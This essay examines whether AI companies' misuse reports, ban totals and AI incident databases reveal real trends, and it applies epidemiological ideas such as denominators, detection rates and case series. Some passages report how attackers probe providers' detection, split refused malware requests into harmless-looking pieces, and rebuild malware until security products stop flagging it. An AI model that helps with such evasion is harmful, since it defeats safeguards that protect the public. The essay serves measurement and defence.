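# Can AI companies' misuse reports and incident databases show real trends?

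## What AI misuse reports count, and how epidemiologists read such counts

Some AI companies publish figures on misuse from their own usage records, such as how many accounts they banned, how many criminal or state-backed networks they cut off, and how many reports they sent to the authorities. Researchers and international bodies also keep public lists of harms in which an AI system played a part, compiled mostly from the news. People cite counts from both sources as evidence that AI misuse is rising or falling. If one of these counts doubles, it may not be simple to tell whether the harm has doubled too.

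Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published such a doubling. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025, a fall of more than a third, and the next edition, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), reports 1.45 million for the second half, about twice as many. The July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the previous figure. Misuse of Claude may well have grown over those two years, but it is very unlikely to have fallen and risen as the number of bans did.

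### How providers count misuse

An AI model's provider is the company that runs it and can see how people use it. The provider's telemetry consists of its records of that use and the automated flags, investigations and account bans that follow from them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles serious cases. The company learns of the activity from its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators then review the activity to learn what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. The company bans the accounts, uses what they learn to improve its classifiers (programs that sort suspect conversations from ordinary ones), and shares the findings "when relevant".

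Ban totals come from the wide end of this funnel. Investigators cannot have read 11.4 million accounts one by one, so automated detection presumably accounts for most of the bans. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, though it does split its 15,079 child-safety reports for the same half-year by how it found the material. Its description of the grounds for a ban has also changed. Until mid-2025, Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Since the second half of 2025, the description has also included the consumer and commercial terms of service and the policy on supported regions. A ban for logging in from an unsupported country can therefore count toward the same total as a ban for writing malware. It is unclear whether Anthropic already banned people on those grounds and left them out of the earlier description.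 Because the new wording arrived with the doubled figure, broader grounds for bans may explain some of the increase.

Company case studies cover a small, selected part of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and influence campaigns. Anthropic warns in the introduction that these cases "aren't typical misuse" because it picked the most notable and novel ones. For a separate study, it chose 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity because it had enough detail on them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps a running tally of networks "disrupted and reported" since February 2024, which *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put at over 40 by October 2025. A network may include many accounts, so the tally uses a different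 unit from Anthropic's ban total. It also grows only when OpenAI decides to report a case.

### How incident databases count harm

An incident database is a public list of AI harms or near misses. Members of the public submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, the most cited of these lists, and editors decide whether each report describes an incident and whether that incident is already listed. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), an entry must involve an AI system and an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents, backed by 5,300 reports.

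Deciding what counts as one incident is hard. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. An editor could enter the scandal as one event or as one event per family, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. Because of such choices, entries vary widely in how much they cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that some entries covered hundreds of instances of a harm and others covered one.

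The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated alternative. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models also classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Software then compares new events with similar ones already listed and merges duplicates. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to enter as a separate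 event, so a story that the press returns to after a month may be counted twice. The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, which an earlier classifier produced, to match.

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for Time, Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that not all of those reach the database. A widely available chart of the same counts, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), has a similar warning. Headlines tend to leave out such caveats.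 In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog called fraud with deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline that described such fraud as happening on an "industrial scale" and credited the finding to a study.

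### Four factors behind one number

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues make the same complaint about raw incident counts. Such counts mix up how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice the harm and report it. Noticing and reporting can move separately, since a provider may find a case and never publish it, so it helps to split them. Any published count of true cases is then the product of four factors:

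**reported count = exposure × harm rate × detection rate × reporting rate**

Exposure, which epidemiologists call the denominator, is the amount of use or the number of people in which the harm could have occurred. The harm rate is the number of true cases per unit of exposure. The detection rate is the share of true cases that anyone finds, and the reporting rate is the share of detected cases that reach the published count. For a ban total, the provider detects cases through flags and investigations. For a news-based database, detection requires someone to notice the harm and recognise AI's part in it. Reporting then requires a journalist to write the story, a reader to submit it and an editor to accept it.

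A hypothetical provider has a million accounts. In the first year, two in every thousand are used to commit fraud with the model, which makes 2,000 true cases. The provider finds a quarter of them and publishes 40% of what it finds, or 200 cases. The next year it publishes 400. Each of the four rows below the first gives a complete explanation for the doubling.

| What changed | Accounts | Cases per 1,000 accounts | True cases | Share found | Share of found cases published | Published count |
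|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 25% | 40% | 200 |
| Exposure doubled | 2,000,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 40% | 400 |
| Harm rate doubled | 1,000,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 25% | 40% | 400 |
| Detection rate doubled | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 50% | 40% | 400 |
| Reporting rate doubled | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 25% | 80% | 400 |

The last column alone can't distinguish these years, yet they call for different responses. The count reaches 400 if there are more customers, each no more likely to commit fraud than before, or if the same number of customers commit fraud at twice the rate. It also reaches 400 if the detector improves or the press office publishes more cases, and in those two years no additional person has been harmed. The opening question, "Has harm doubled?", is ambiguous too. It can mean the total number of true cases, which doubled in two of the four explanations,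 or the risk for a given amount of use, which doubled in one.

In real years, several factors change at once. Suppose that the invented provider triples its accounts, doubles its detection rate and, through better safeguards, cuts the harm rate to a third of what it was. Three times two times one third is two, so the published count doubles again, although the number of true cases hasn't changed and each account is a third as likely to be a fraudster's. In general, the ratio of one year's count to the previous year's is the product of four ratios, and knowing that the count doubled isn't enough to work out any one of them.

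In the first year, only one true case in ten reached the public (a quarter were found, and 40% of those were published). If that share stays the same, the published count doubles when the true cases double, even though most cases remain hidden. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason, since a constant bias cancels out when two years are compared. An incomplete count can therefore track a trend quite well, but it becomes hard to interpret if the share of cases it misses changes and outsiders don't know by how much.

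The identity also assumes that every published case is genuine, but published counts include mistakes. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. The OECD's older classifier had a sensitivity of 90% on its test examples, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. Specificity is harder to observe from outside, though appeals offer some evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals, up from about one for every thirty in the previous half-year. The detectors may have begun to flag more innocent people, the reviewers may have grown more lenient, or a different sort of user may have started to appeal. How far such errors distort a total depends on prevalence, the share of all users, accounts or conversations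 that are true cases.

### Why disease surveillance is the model

Health agencies have long worked with numbers of this kind. Not everyone who falls ill sees a doctor, results come in late, and a country that tests more people finds more infections whether or not more people are ill. Agencies assume the count is incomplete and try to estimate by how much. Mengesha and colleagues quote the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that the aim is to draw "sensible conclusions from imperfect data". According to Abraham and colleagues, agencies correct for delay, divide by exposure, and sort an outbreak into broad phases instead of insisting on a precise number. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not wait for good data, so agencies told them whether the disease was emerging, accelerating, peaking, declining or endemic (present at a steady background level).

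Epidemiologists start with a case definition, the written rule for what counts as one case. If the rule changes between two years, the counts for those years measure different things and can't be compared unless someone recounts the cases under one rule. AI incident counts have no common rule. The AI Incident Database includes near misses as incidents, while the OECD requires actual harm and classifies events without it as hazards. Before November 2024, the OECD's monitor used a looser definition that also included deviations from a system's expected performance. The same year of AI use could therefore produce three different totals, each correct under its own definition.

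Events appear in a count only after a reporting delay, which Abraham and colleagues put at days to months for AI incidents. Our World in Data notes that the AI Incident Database is still adding entries for past years, so the latest year on any chart is likely to be the least complete. Epidemiologists use nowcasting to estimate how many recent events have happened but not yet been reported. For cases that would never be reported, they use capture-recapture, which estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two or more lists. A provider, unlike a news database, can also draw a fixed sample, a random sample of use that it selects and labels the same way each period, so that an improved detector does not affect the comparison between periods.

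The denominator of a rate needs as much care as the count of cases. The OECD remarks that AI incidents seem to attract more media attention than they used to but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is an attempt at a rate, but its denominator is the volume of news about AI, which may grow faster or slower than the use of AI.

The proposal to treat AI incidents this way comes from a fairly small group. Both papers originate with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and share three authors, one of whom, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote the editors' account of the AI Incident Database. This overlap does not weaken the arithmetic, which anyone can check, but it means that agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

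### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike viruses, people who misuse AI can learn that detection has improved. Anthropic reports that persistent actors continuously test its safeguards and try to get round its detection measures. Its September 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Those products were the victims' defences, not Anthropic's, but a group that does this probably tests an AI provider's detectors too. In another case, an attacker worked for about three weeks through an AI access key stolen from one of the victims, so the activity would at first have looked like a legitimate customer's.

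Epidemiologists can often treat the detection rate as a property of the testing system. In AI misuse, the rate depends partly on the people the provider is trying to detect, and it may be lowest for the most capable of them. Better detection can also drive them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that a single operation may use different AI models at different stages. If a provider improves its detectors and fraudsters move to a competitor, its count may fall while the number of victims stays the same. The difference from epidemiology is one of degree, since patients sometimes avoid tests and pathogens evolve, but it is large.

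Misuse counts also differ from disease counts because the provider doing the counting sells the product being misused, whereas a government earns nothing from infections, even if an outbreak embarrasses it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company told prospective investors in a filing that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. Providers can also have a reason to report many bans, since a large total can make them look vigilant as easily as it can make their product look dangerous. The filing is not evidence that Anthropic distorts its figures. But the provider chooses the case definition, tunes the detectors, holds the denominator and decides what to publish, so an outsider who wants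 to check any of these has to ask a company with money at stake.

Readers of these figures take three positions. Providers publish threat reports on the assumption that investigators who see the actual activity can recognise a change in misuse when it happens, even if no total captures it. Sceptics reply that even a careful count is almost no guide to risk until it is compared with the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues take a position between these two. They hold that analysts can correct imperfect counts well enough to judge whether a harm is rising or falling, provided that they first define exactly what they are counting, and among whom, and admit when the evidence is too thin.

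## The case that AI companies' records show real trends

AI providers can observe misuse as it happens, including failed attempts and plans that never become public, while databases built from news reports cannot. The case that providers' records show real trends rests on this large advantage.

### What a provider can see

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, whose operators produced social media comments and images about American data centres and tariffs. Few people engaged with the posts, so journalists had little reason to cover them, and an incident database would probably have missed both campaigns. OpenAI could still see what the operators asked for and what the model refused to write, such as personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. It also learned part of their strategy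 because they used ChatGPT to polish internal reports on how to build credible accounts and keep social media platforms from detecting them.

AI companies' usage records can also reveal AI's part in an operation when the public output barely shows it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Readers of that research would have had no reason to suspect a chatbot, but the people running the campaign were using ChatGPT to forge leaked documents.

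Outside evidence sometimes supports a provider's reports. Two months before Anthropic's September 2026 report described a suspected Russian espionage group, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own account of a method the group used to steal data and deliver malware. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. Such overlaps make it hard to dismiss the individual cases as inventions or misreadings, but they also mean that one actor can appear in two companies' counts.

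Companies can see a request without recognising its purpose, though. OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a grey zone of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. In one case from October 2025, its models refused a malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify what happened next. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could see the consultant building it, but the finished system ran on other AI models on local machines. It therefore kept working after Anthropic banned the account, and Anthropic could not see the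 state using it.

### Why the mix of cases is harder to dismiss than the total

A change in the mix of cases is much less open to the sceptics' objection that misuse counts rise when more people use the product. Suppose a provider catches 1,000 malicious accounts in one year and judges 300 of them serious. If its customer base doubles and nothing else changes, it will catch 2,000 the next year and judge 600 serious, so the serious share will still be 30%. If the share instead rises to 50%, growth in use alone can't explain the change, and readers can tell this without knowing how many customers the provider has.

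Better detection cancels out in the same way if it raises the chance of catching serious and minor offenders by the same proportion, but not if the provider mainly gets better at catching serious ones. So a provider that reports a share doesn't have to assume that detection and use both stayed constant, only that detection didn't shift towards one kind of case. OpenAI appeals to something like this when it writes that comparing the networks it has disrupted lets it "identify trends in how uses of AI are evolving". That claim is about how people misuse its models, which OpenAI can partly learn from cases, and not about how many people do.

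OpenAI has also published a ratio of this kind, estimating in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. Only a company that sees both innocent and criminal use could make that comparison. If OpenAI repeated the estimate every six months by the same method, a change in the ratio would be informative even if ChatGPT had grown.

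### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* is the most detailed attempt to measure a change in the mix of misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarized what each account holder had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broad aims an attacker pursues at different stages.

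Most of this activity was preparation. Two thirds of the actors (560 of the 832) used Claude to help write malware, while only 54 used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network they had already broken into (lateral movement). As a group, those 54 ranked highest on the study's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100.

Guru and colleagues build the score from three parts. Up to 35 points are for threat, based on how clear the actor's intent is, how skilled the actor seems, what outside intelligence indicates and how hard the actor tries to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools. Up to 35 more are for what they call vulnerability, or how far the model could enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct programmatic access score highest here because they can automate actions. The last 30 points are for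 impact, which combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

The team adds these parts together, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Multiplication gives zero if any part is zero, so a novice who accidentally built a working cyberweapon would score zero for lack of intent, even though the other parts were high. The drawback of adding, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in scores does not show a rise in successful attacks.

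The share of actors scored at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The techniques also shifted as one would expect if attackers were using AI later in their operations. Searching for valid accounts inside a breached system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the building of attack tools by 12%. The authors conclude that actors are moving towards riskier activities without needing to become more skilled.

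### How well the study supports that conclusion

The median actor used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, which helps the authors' case that attackers changed which techniques they used and how much the model contributed. If investigators had only begun to keep fuller records, their summaries would have mentioned more techniques per account, and some actors would have looked more dangerous simply because Anthropic knew more about them. The unchanged median makes this explanation less likely. It also counts against the idea that the second group of attackers was just busier than the first.

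However, the flat median leaves open many explanations for a rise in risk scores, because the number of techniques correlates only weakly with the score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The most obvious is that Anthropic became better at finding dangerous actors in particular. Anthropic concedes that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase", and a large enough bias toward such actors in detection or selection could produce the whole shift. Anthropic also reports that it is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. This is sensible, but if Anthropic repeats the study, the share of high-risk actors will probably rise even if attackers behave exactly as before.

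Changes of about a tenth in a few techniques also don't obviously explain a rise of 22.6 percentage points in the share of actors at medium risk or above. Many actors may have scored just below medium in the first half, so that a small increase moved them over the line. Or other parts of the score may have changed. Some points depend on how far the model could enable the harm, so the same request might score higher when made to a more capable model. In that case the better model would have caused a real increase in risk, even if the attackers were no more dangerous.

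About 80% of the actors in the study used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the scoring rule favours coding agents, so a move towards them could have raised the scores automatically. But the study found that actors who used only the chat interface, only programmatic access or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which suggests that the interface made little difference. Removing the skill grade from the score also barely changed the ranking of the 832 actors. That doesn't show whether the share at medium risk would still have risen from 33.5% to 56.1% without the skill grade, because everyone's score can go up while the ranking stays the same.

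The study is decent evidence that the mix of cyber misuse Anthropic investigates in detail became more dangerous over that year, but weaker evidence that the same is true of all cyber misuse on Claude. The sample includes only accounts with detailed records, and the people using those accounts may differ from others who misuse Claude. In 2025, which mostly overlaps with the study period, Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons, or roughly 2,600 for every account in the sample.

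### A larger share is not a larger number

The study's first key finding begins, "The number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing". The half-year percentages don't show whether this is true, because they give only the share of actors at medium risk or above. Suppose the true number of malicious cyber actors on Claude had halved, from 1,000 to 500, while that share rose as the study found. The number of riskier actors would have fallen from 335 to about 280. With these percentages, the riskier group grows unless the total falls by about 40% or more.

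Comparing the number of accounts in each half of the sample would not help much either, because that number depends on how many cases Anthropic documented well enough to include. The study also reports "an increasing number of actors" asking for help with work inside breached networks. Investigators who read these cases every day may well be right, and it would be odd if cybercriminals had ignored a tool that so many programmers have taken up. But readers have to take this observation from casework on trust, whereas the change in the share is at least a measurement. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's short summary of the study, is more careful. It leaves growth in the number of actors out of the main conclusions and calls the rise in risk scores "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

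### Threat reports as case series

OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports are case series, the term medical researchers use for a set of detailed descriptions of patients with the same condition. In June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control published a case series about five young men in Los Angeles with a rare form of pneumonia. It turned out to be the first published account of AIDS. The five cases were enough to alert doctors that something unusual was making people ill, but not to show how many people had the disease or how fast it was spreading. For that, epidemiologists need a rate, based on a full count or a representative sample of cases. OpenAI has published something close to a rate for one sensitive kind of conversation, estimating that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

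A good case series can establish that a kind of misuse exists. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives six examples, from China, Russia and Yemen, of the use of Claude to write software for conventional weapons, which the company considers a new form of misuse. One solid example would have been enough to show that it happens. A case series can also explain how misuse works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the full version of its February report, compares several scam operations that approached victims in different ways, including text messages, fake job offers and social media advertisements. All of them used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. A bank or a social media company can use that finding without knowing whether such scams are becoming more common.

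A case can also show that a development had happened by a certain date, though not when it began. Google has reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes was developed with AI. If Google is right, attackers could develop such exploits with AI by the time it found this one, and some may already have been doing so for months.

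A case series is weak evidence of how often something happens, but some of the claims about cyber trends in Anthropic's September 2026 report need only a few good cases. The company argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each attacked multiple victims, in campaigns that it judges would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. If these descriptions are accurate, they support the claim even if such attackers are rare. Anthropic also reports that in most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or directed the attack rather than just answering questions. But the company picked the most notable and novel cases, and autonomous attacks were both, so this majority is weak evidence about ordinary misuse.

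The absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harm. The safeguards may well work, but finding no cases is stronger evidence of that when millions of people use a model every day than when few do, and the report does not compare how much the models are used.

OpenAI's reports are also hard to compare with one another, because their format keeps changing. The October 2025 edition was a round-up with seven sections of case studies on malware, scams, surveillance and propaganda. The June 2026 report covered only the two Chinese campaigns, which touched on OpenAI's own business. One opposed the building of data centres, and the other had links to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*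 (2026), published that August, covered one campaign, and that October's report covered two. The number of cases per report has fallen sharply since 2025, but the fall reflects how OpenAI divides its findings among reports.

Comparisons between companies are also risky. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic described lone operators doing the work of teams. AI models improved a great deal in between, so the contrast may reflect a real change, but the two companies studied different products, users and selections of cases. Anthropic's comparison with its own earlier work is more reliable. In November 2025 it documented one suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to run attacks largely without human involvement, and by September 2026 it had found the same approach in every class of actor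 it investigated. This is fairly good evidence that the method has spread to new kinds of attacker, but it doesn't show how many attackers use it.

Google's reports draw on a wider range of sources. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from misuse of Google's Gemini model, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's work matters most here because a victim can discover a break-in whether or not an AI company's classifiers flagged the attacker. If Mandiant's investigators see more use of AI in the attacks they investigate, a change in Gemini's detectors can't be the reason. The May edition described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and the November edition is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Both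 are judgements by experienced analysts, and they agree with Anthropic's about the direction of change.

John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, went further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying we can now assume that all threat actors use AI in some capacity. If he is right, counting attackers who use AI will soon be almost the same as counting all attackers. It would then be more useful to ask what they use it for, and casework is the best way to find out.

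### Ban totals and other routine figures

Routine totals avoid one weakness of the case studies, since nobody picks the most interesting bans. The longest such series discussed here starts with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and runs to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also publishes the numbers of appeals and overturned bans, which are used to calculate the last two columns.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 1,000 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
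|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 33 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 36 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 35 | 11 |

Bans increased hugely in 2026, and appeals grew almost as fast. This is weak evidence that the bans reached a similar mix of people as before, only far more of them. If most of the extra bans had fallen on throwaway accounts, appeals should have grown much more slowly, because the owners would have opened new accounts instead. But fraudsters can appeal too, and some may automate their appeals. Anthropic also later overturned some of the extra bans.

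None of this shows whether misuse grew. Because the totals combine every reason for a ban, they can't support the argument from the mix of cases either. A breakdown by reason would change that, and so would a count of operations alongside accounts, because a single operation can involve thousands of accounts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic traced 5,380 fraudulent accounts to one network through which the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed requests to Claude. That is more than six times the number of accounts in the whole cyber study.

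OpenAI has begun to report how many referrals it makes to the police. It made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell whether this is more or fewer than before. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

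## The case that counts mean little without a measure of use

A second quarter's figure would show whether OpenAI was making more referrals to the police, but not whether its users had become more dangerous. At its October developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. A year later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. Referrals could therefore rise by almost half in a year with no change in how people behave or how OpenAI decides whom to report.

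Sceptics think this problem makes most published counts a very poor guide to risk. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Michael Santoro (2026) calls it "the single most important unsolved measurement challenge in AI governance today". Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, came to the problem while advising the project that sorts AI harms into phases, as health agencies do with outbreaks. He argues that a count of harms is "uninterpretable" without the number of opportunities for harm, since any of the four factors could have doubled the count.

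A count alone can't show the risk for a given amount of use, and Santoro shows that it is often hard to choose the denominator, let alone measure it. Still, calling counts "uninterpretable" goes a little too far, since a complete count of fraud victims would matter to the police however the number of ChatGPT users had changed.

### Opportunities for harm in hiring and healthcare

Santoro treats self-driving cars as an exception because regulators know how many miles they cover. Hiring is more typical. He cites a Harvard Business School report that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and that more than 90% of employers with such software use it for the first round of screening. These figures count employers rather than decisions, so they can't serve as the denominator for an applicant's risk. Suppose one employer's software screens 1,000 applicants in one year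 and 10,000 in the next, and wrongly rejects 1% of them each year. Wrongful rejections per employer rise tenfold, although each applicant's risk stays the same. To calculate that risk, a researcher would need to know how many decisions AI had shaped. According to Santoro, employers don't have to disclose this and no regulator tracks it.

Hospitals keep better records, but they have at least three reasonable denominators. The smallest unit is a single output of an AI system, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor looks at it. A larger one is a decision in which the system made a recommendation and a clinician responded. The largest is a patient's whole encounter with the hospital, if an AI system was active at any point. A hospital might record 20 AI-related injuries in a year with 10,000 such encounters, 40,000 such decisions and 2 million outputs. Its injury rate would be 1 in 500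 encounters, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 1 in 100,000 outputs.

All three rates are correct, but they can move differently. If the hospital sets its software to recalculate every risk score four times as often, the rate per output falls by about three quarters without making anyone safer. Santoro adds that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output points to the software, while a rate per decision also includes the clinicians who acted on its advice. None of the three shows that AI caused the injuries, because that would require a comparison with patients treated without it. An overall rate can also stay level while it rises for uninsured patients and falls for everyone else, so Santoro wants hospitals to break it down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

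For deepfakes, he suggests that the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which they could do harm. A case of AI-written propaganda shows how much counts of files and viewers can differ. An account linked to a Russian network generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six matching posts on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. A rate per generated post would give those two equal weight.

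### Users, conversations, tokens and agent hours

Providers of chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) could divide the number of misuse cases by weekly users, conversations, hours agents spend working, or tokens, the fragments of text providers use to measure traffic. The choice matters because these quantities are growing at very different speeds.

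*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly users of Google's Gemini app grew by just over half in the year to October 2026. Traffic from developers who build on Google's models grew by 40% in a single quarter, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace it would almost quadruple in a year. The use of agents seems to have grown faster still. The software vendor Panto estimates that Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work, had under 1 million weekly users in February and 7 to 8 million by mid-July. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) puts the number at 5 million in June. User counts still don't measure how many hours agents run, since one user may run an agent for ten minutes and another may run twenty of them all night.

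Definitions of user counts can also differ between companies and change over time. Google reports monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's 2025 figure was for ChatGPT, but its 2026 figure was for its "collective" weekly users, which may include people who use only its other products.

Suppose a provider knows of every case in which someone used its agents to commit fraud, so changes in detection or reporting can't affect the count. In one year, cases rise from 1,000 to 3,000.

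| Denominator | First year | Second year | Rate in first year | Rate in second year | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 150 million | 10 per million | 20 per million | Doubled |
| Conversations | 10 billion | 20 billion | 100 per billion | 150 per billion | Up by half |
| Tokens | 100 trillion | 600 trillion | 10 per trillion | 5 per trillion | Halved |
| Agent hours | 50 million | 500 million | 20 per million | 6 per million | Down 70% |

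The provider could truthfully report either that fraud per user had doubled or that fraud per agent hour had fallen by 70%, and it would probably prefer to report the second if it were about to go public.

Which rate is more informative depends partly on whether the harm is an accident or a crime. Agent hours are a natural denominator for accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files by mistake, because an accident could happen in any hour of work. But when an honest company leaves its agents running overnight, it adds agent hours without creating any new opportunity for fraud, which lowers the fraud rate. The 70% fall in the table could therefore come entirely from honest customers running their agents for more hours, with no drop in the amount of fraud.

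For deliberate misuse, a rate per user shows a provider how common offenders are among its customers. OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning is also a rate per user. A rate per potential victim would often be more informative to the public. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer were likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. These offenders are a tiny share of more than a billion users, but their victims might be a noticeable share of the young Indonesian men they targeted.

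### When misuse moves elsewhere

Even with the right denominator, measured perfectly, a provider would know only what happened on its own service. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding offenders who seemed to use several AI models. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they did.

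In one case, OpenAI found out what happened after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, though few people had viewed them. Other reports from this user described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and DeepSeek and Qwen models running on its own machines.

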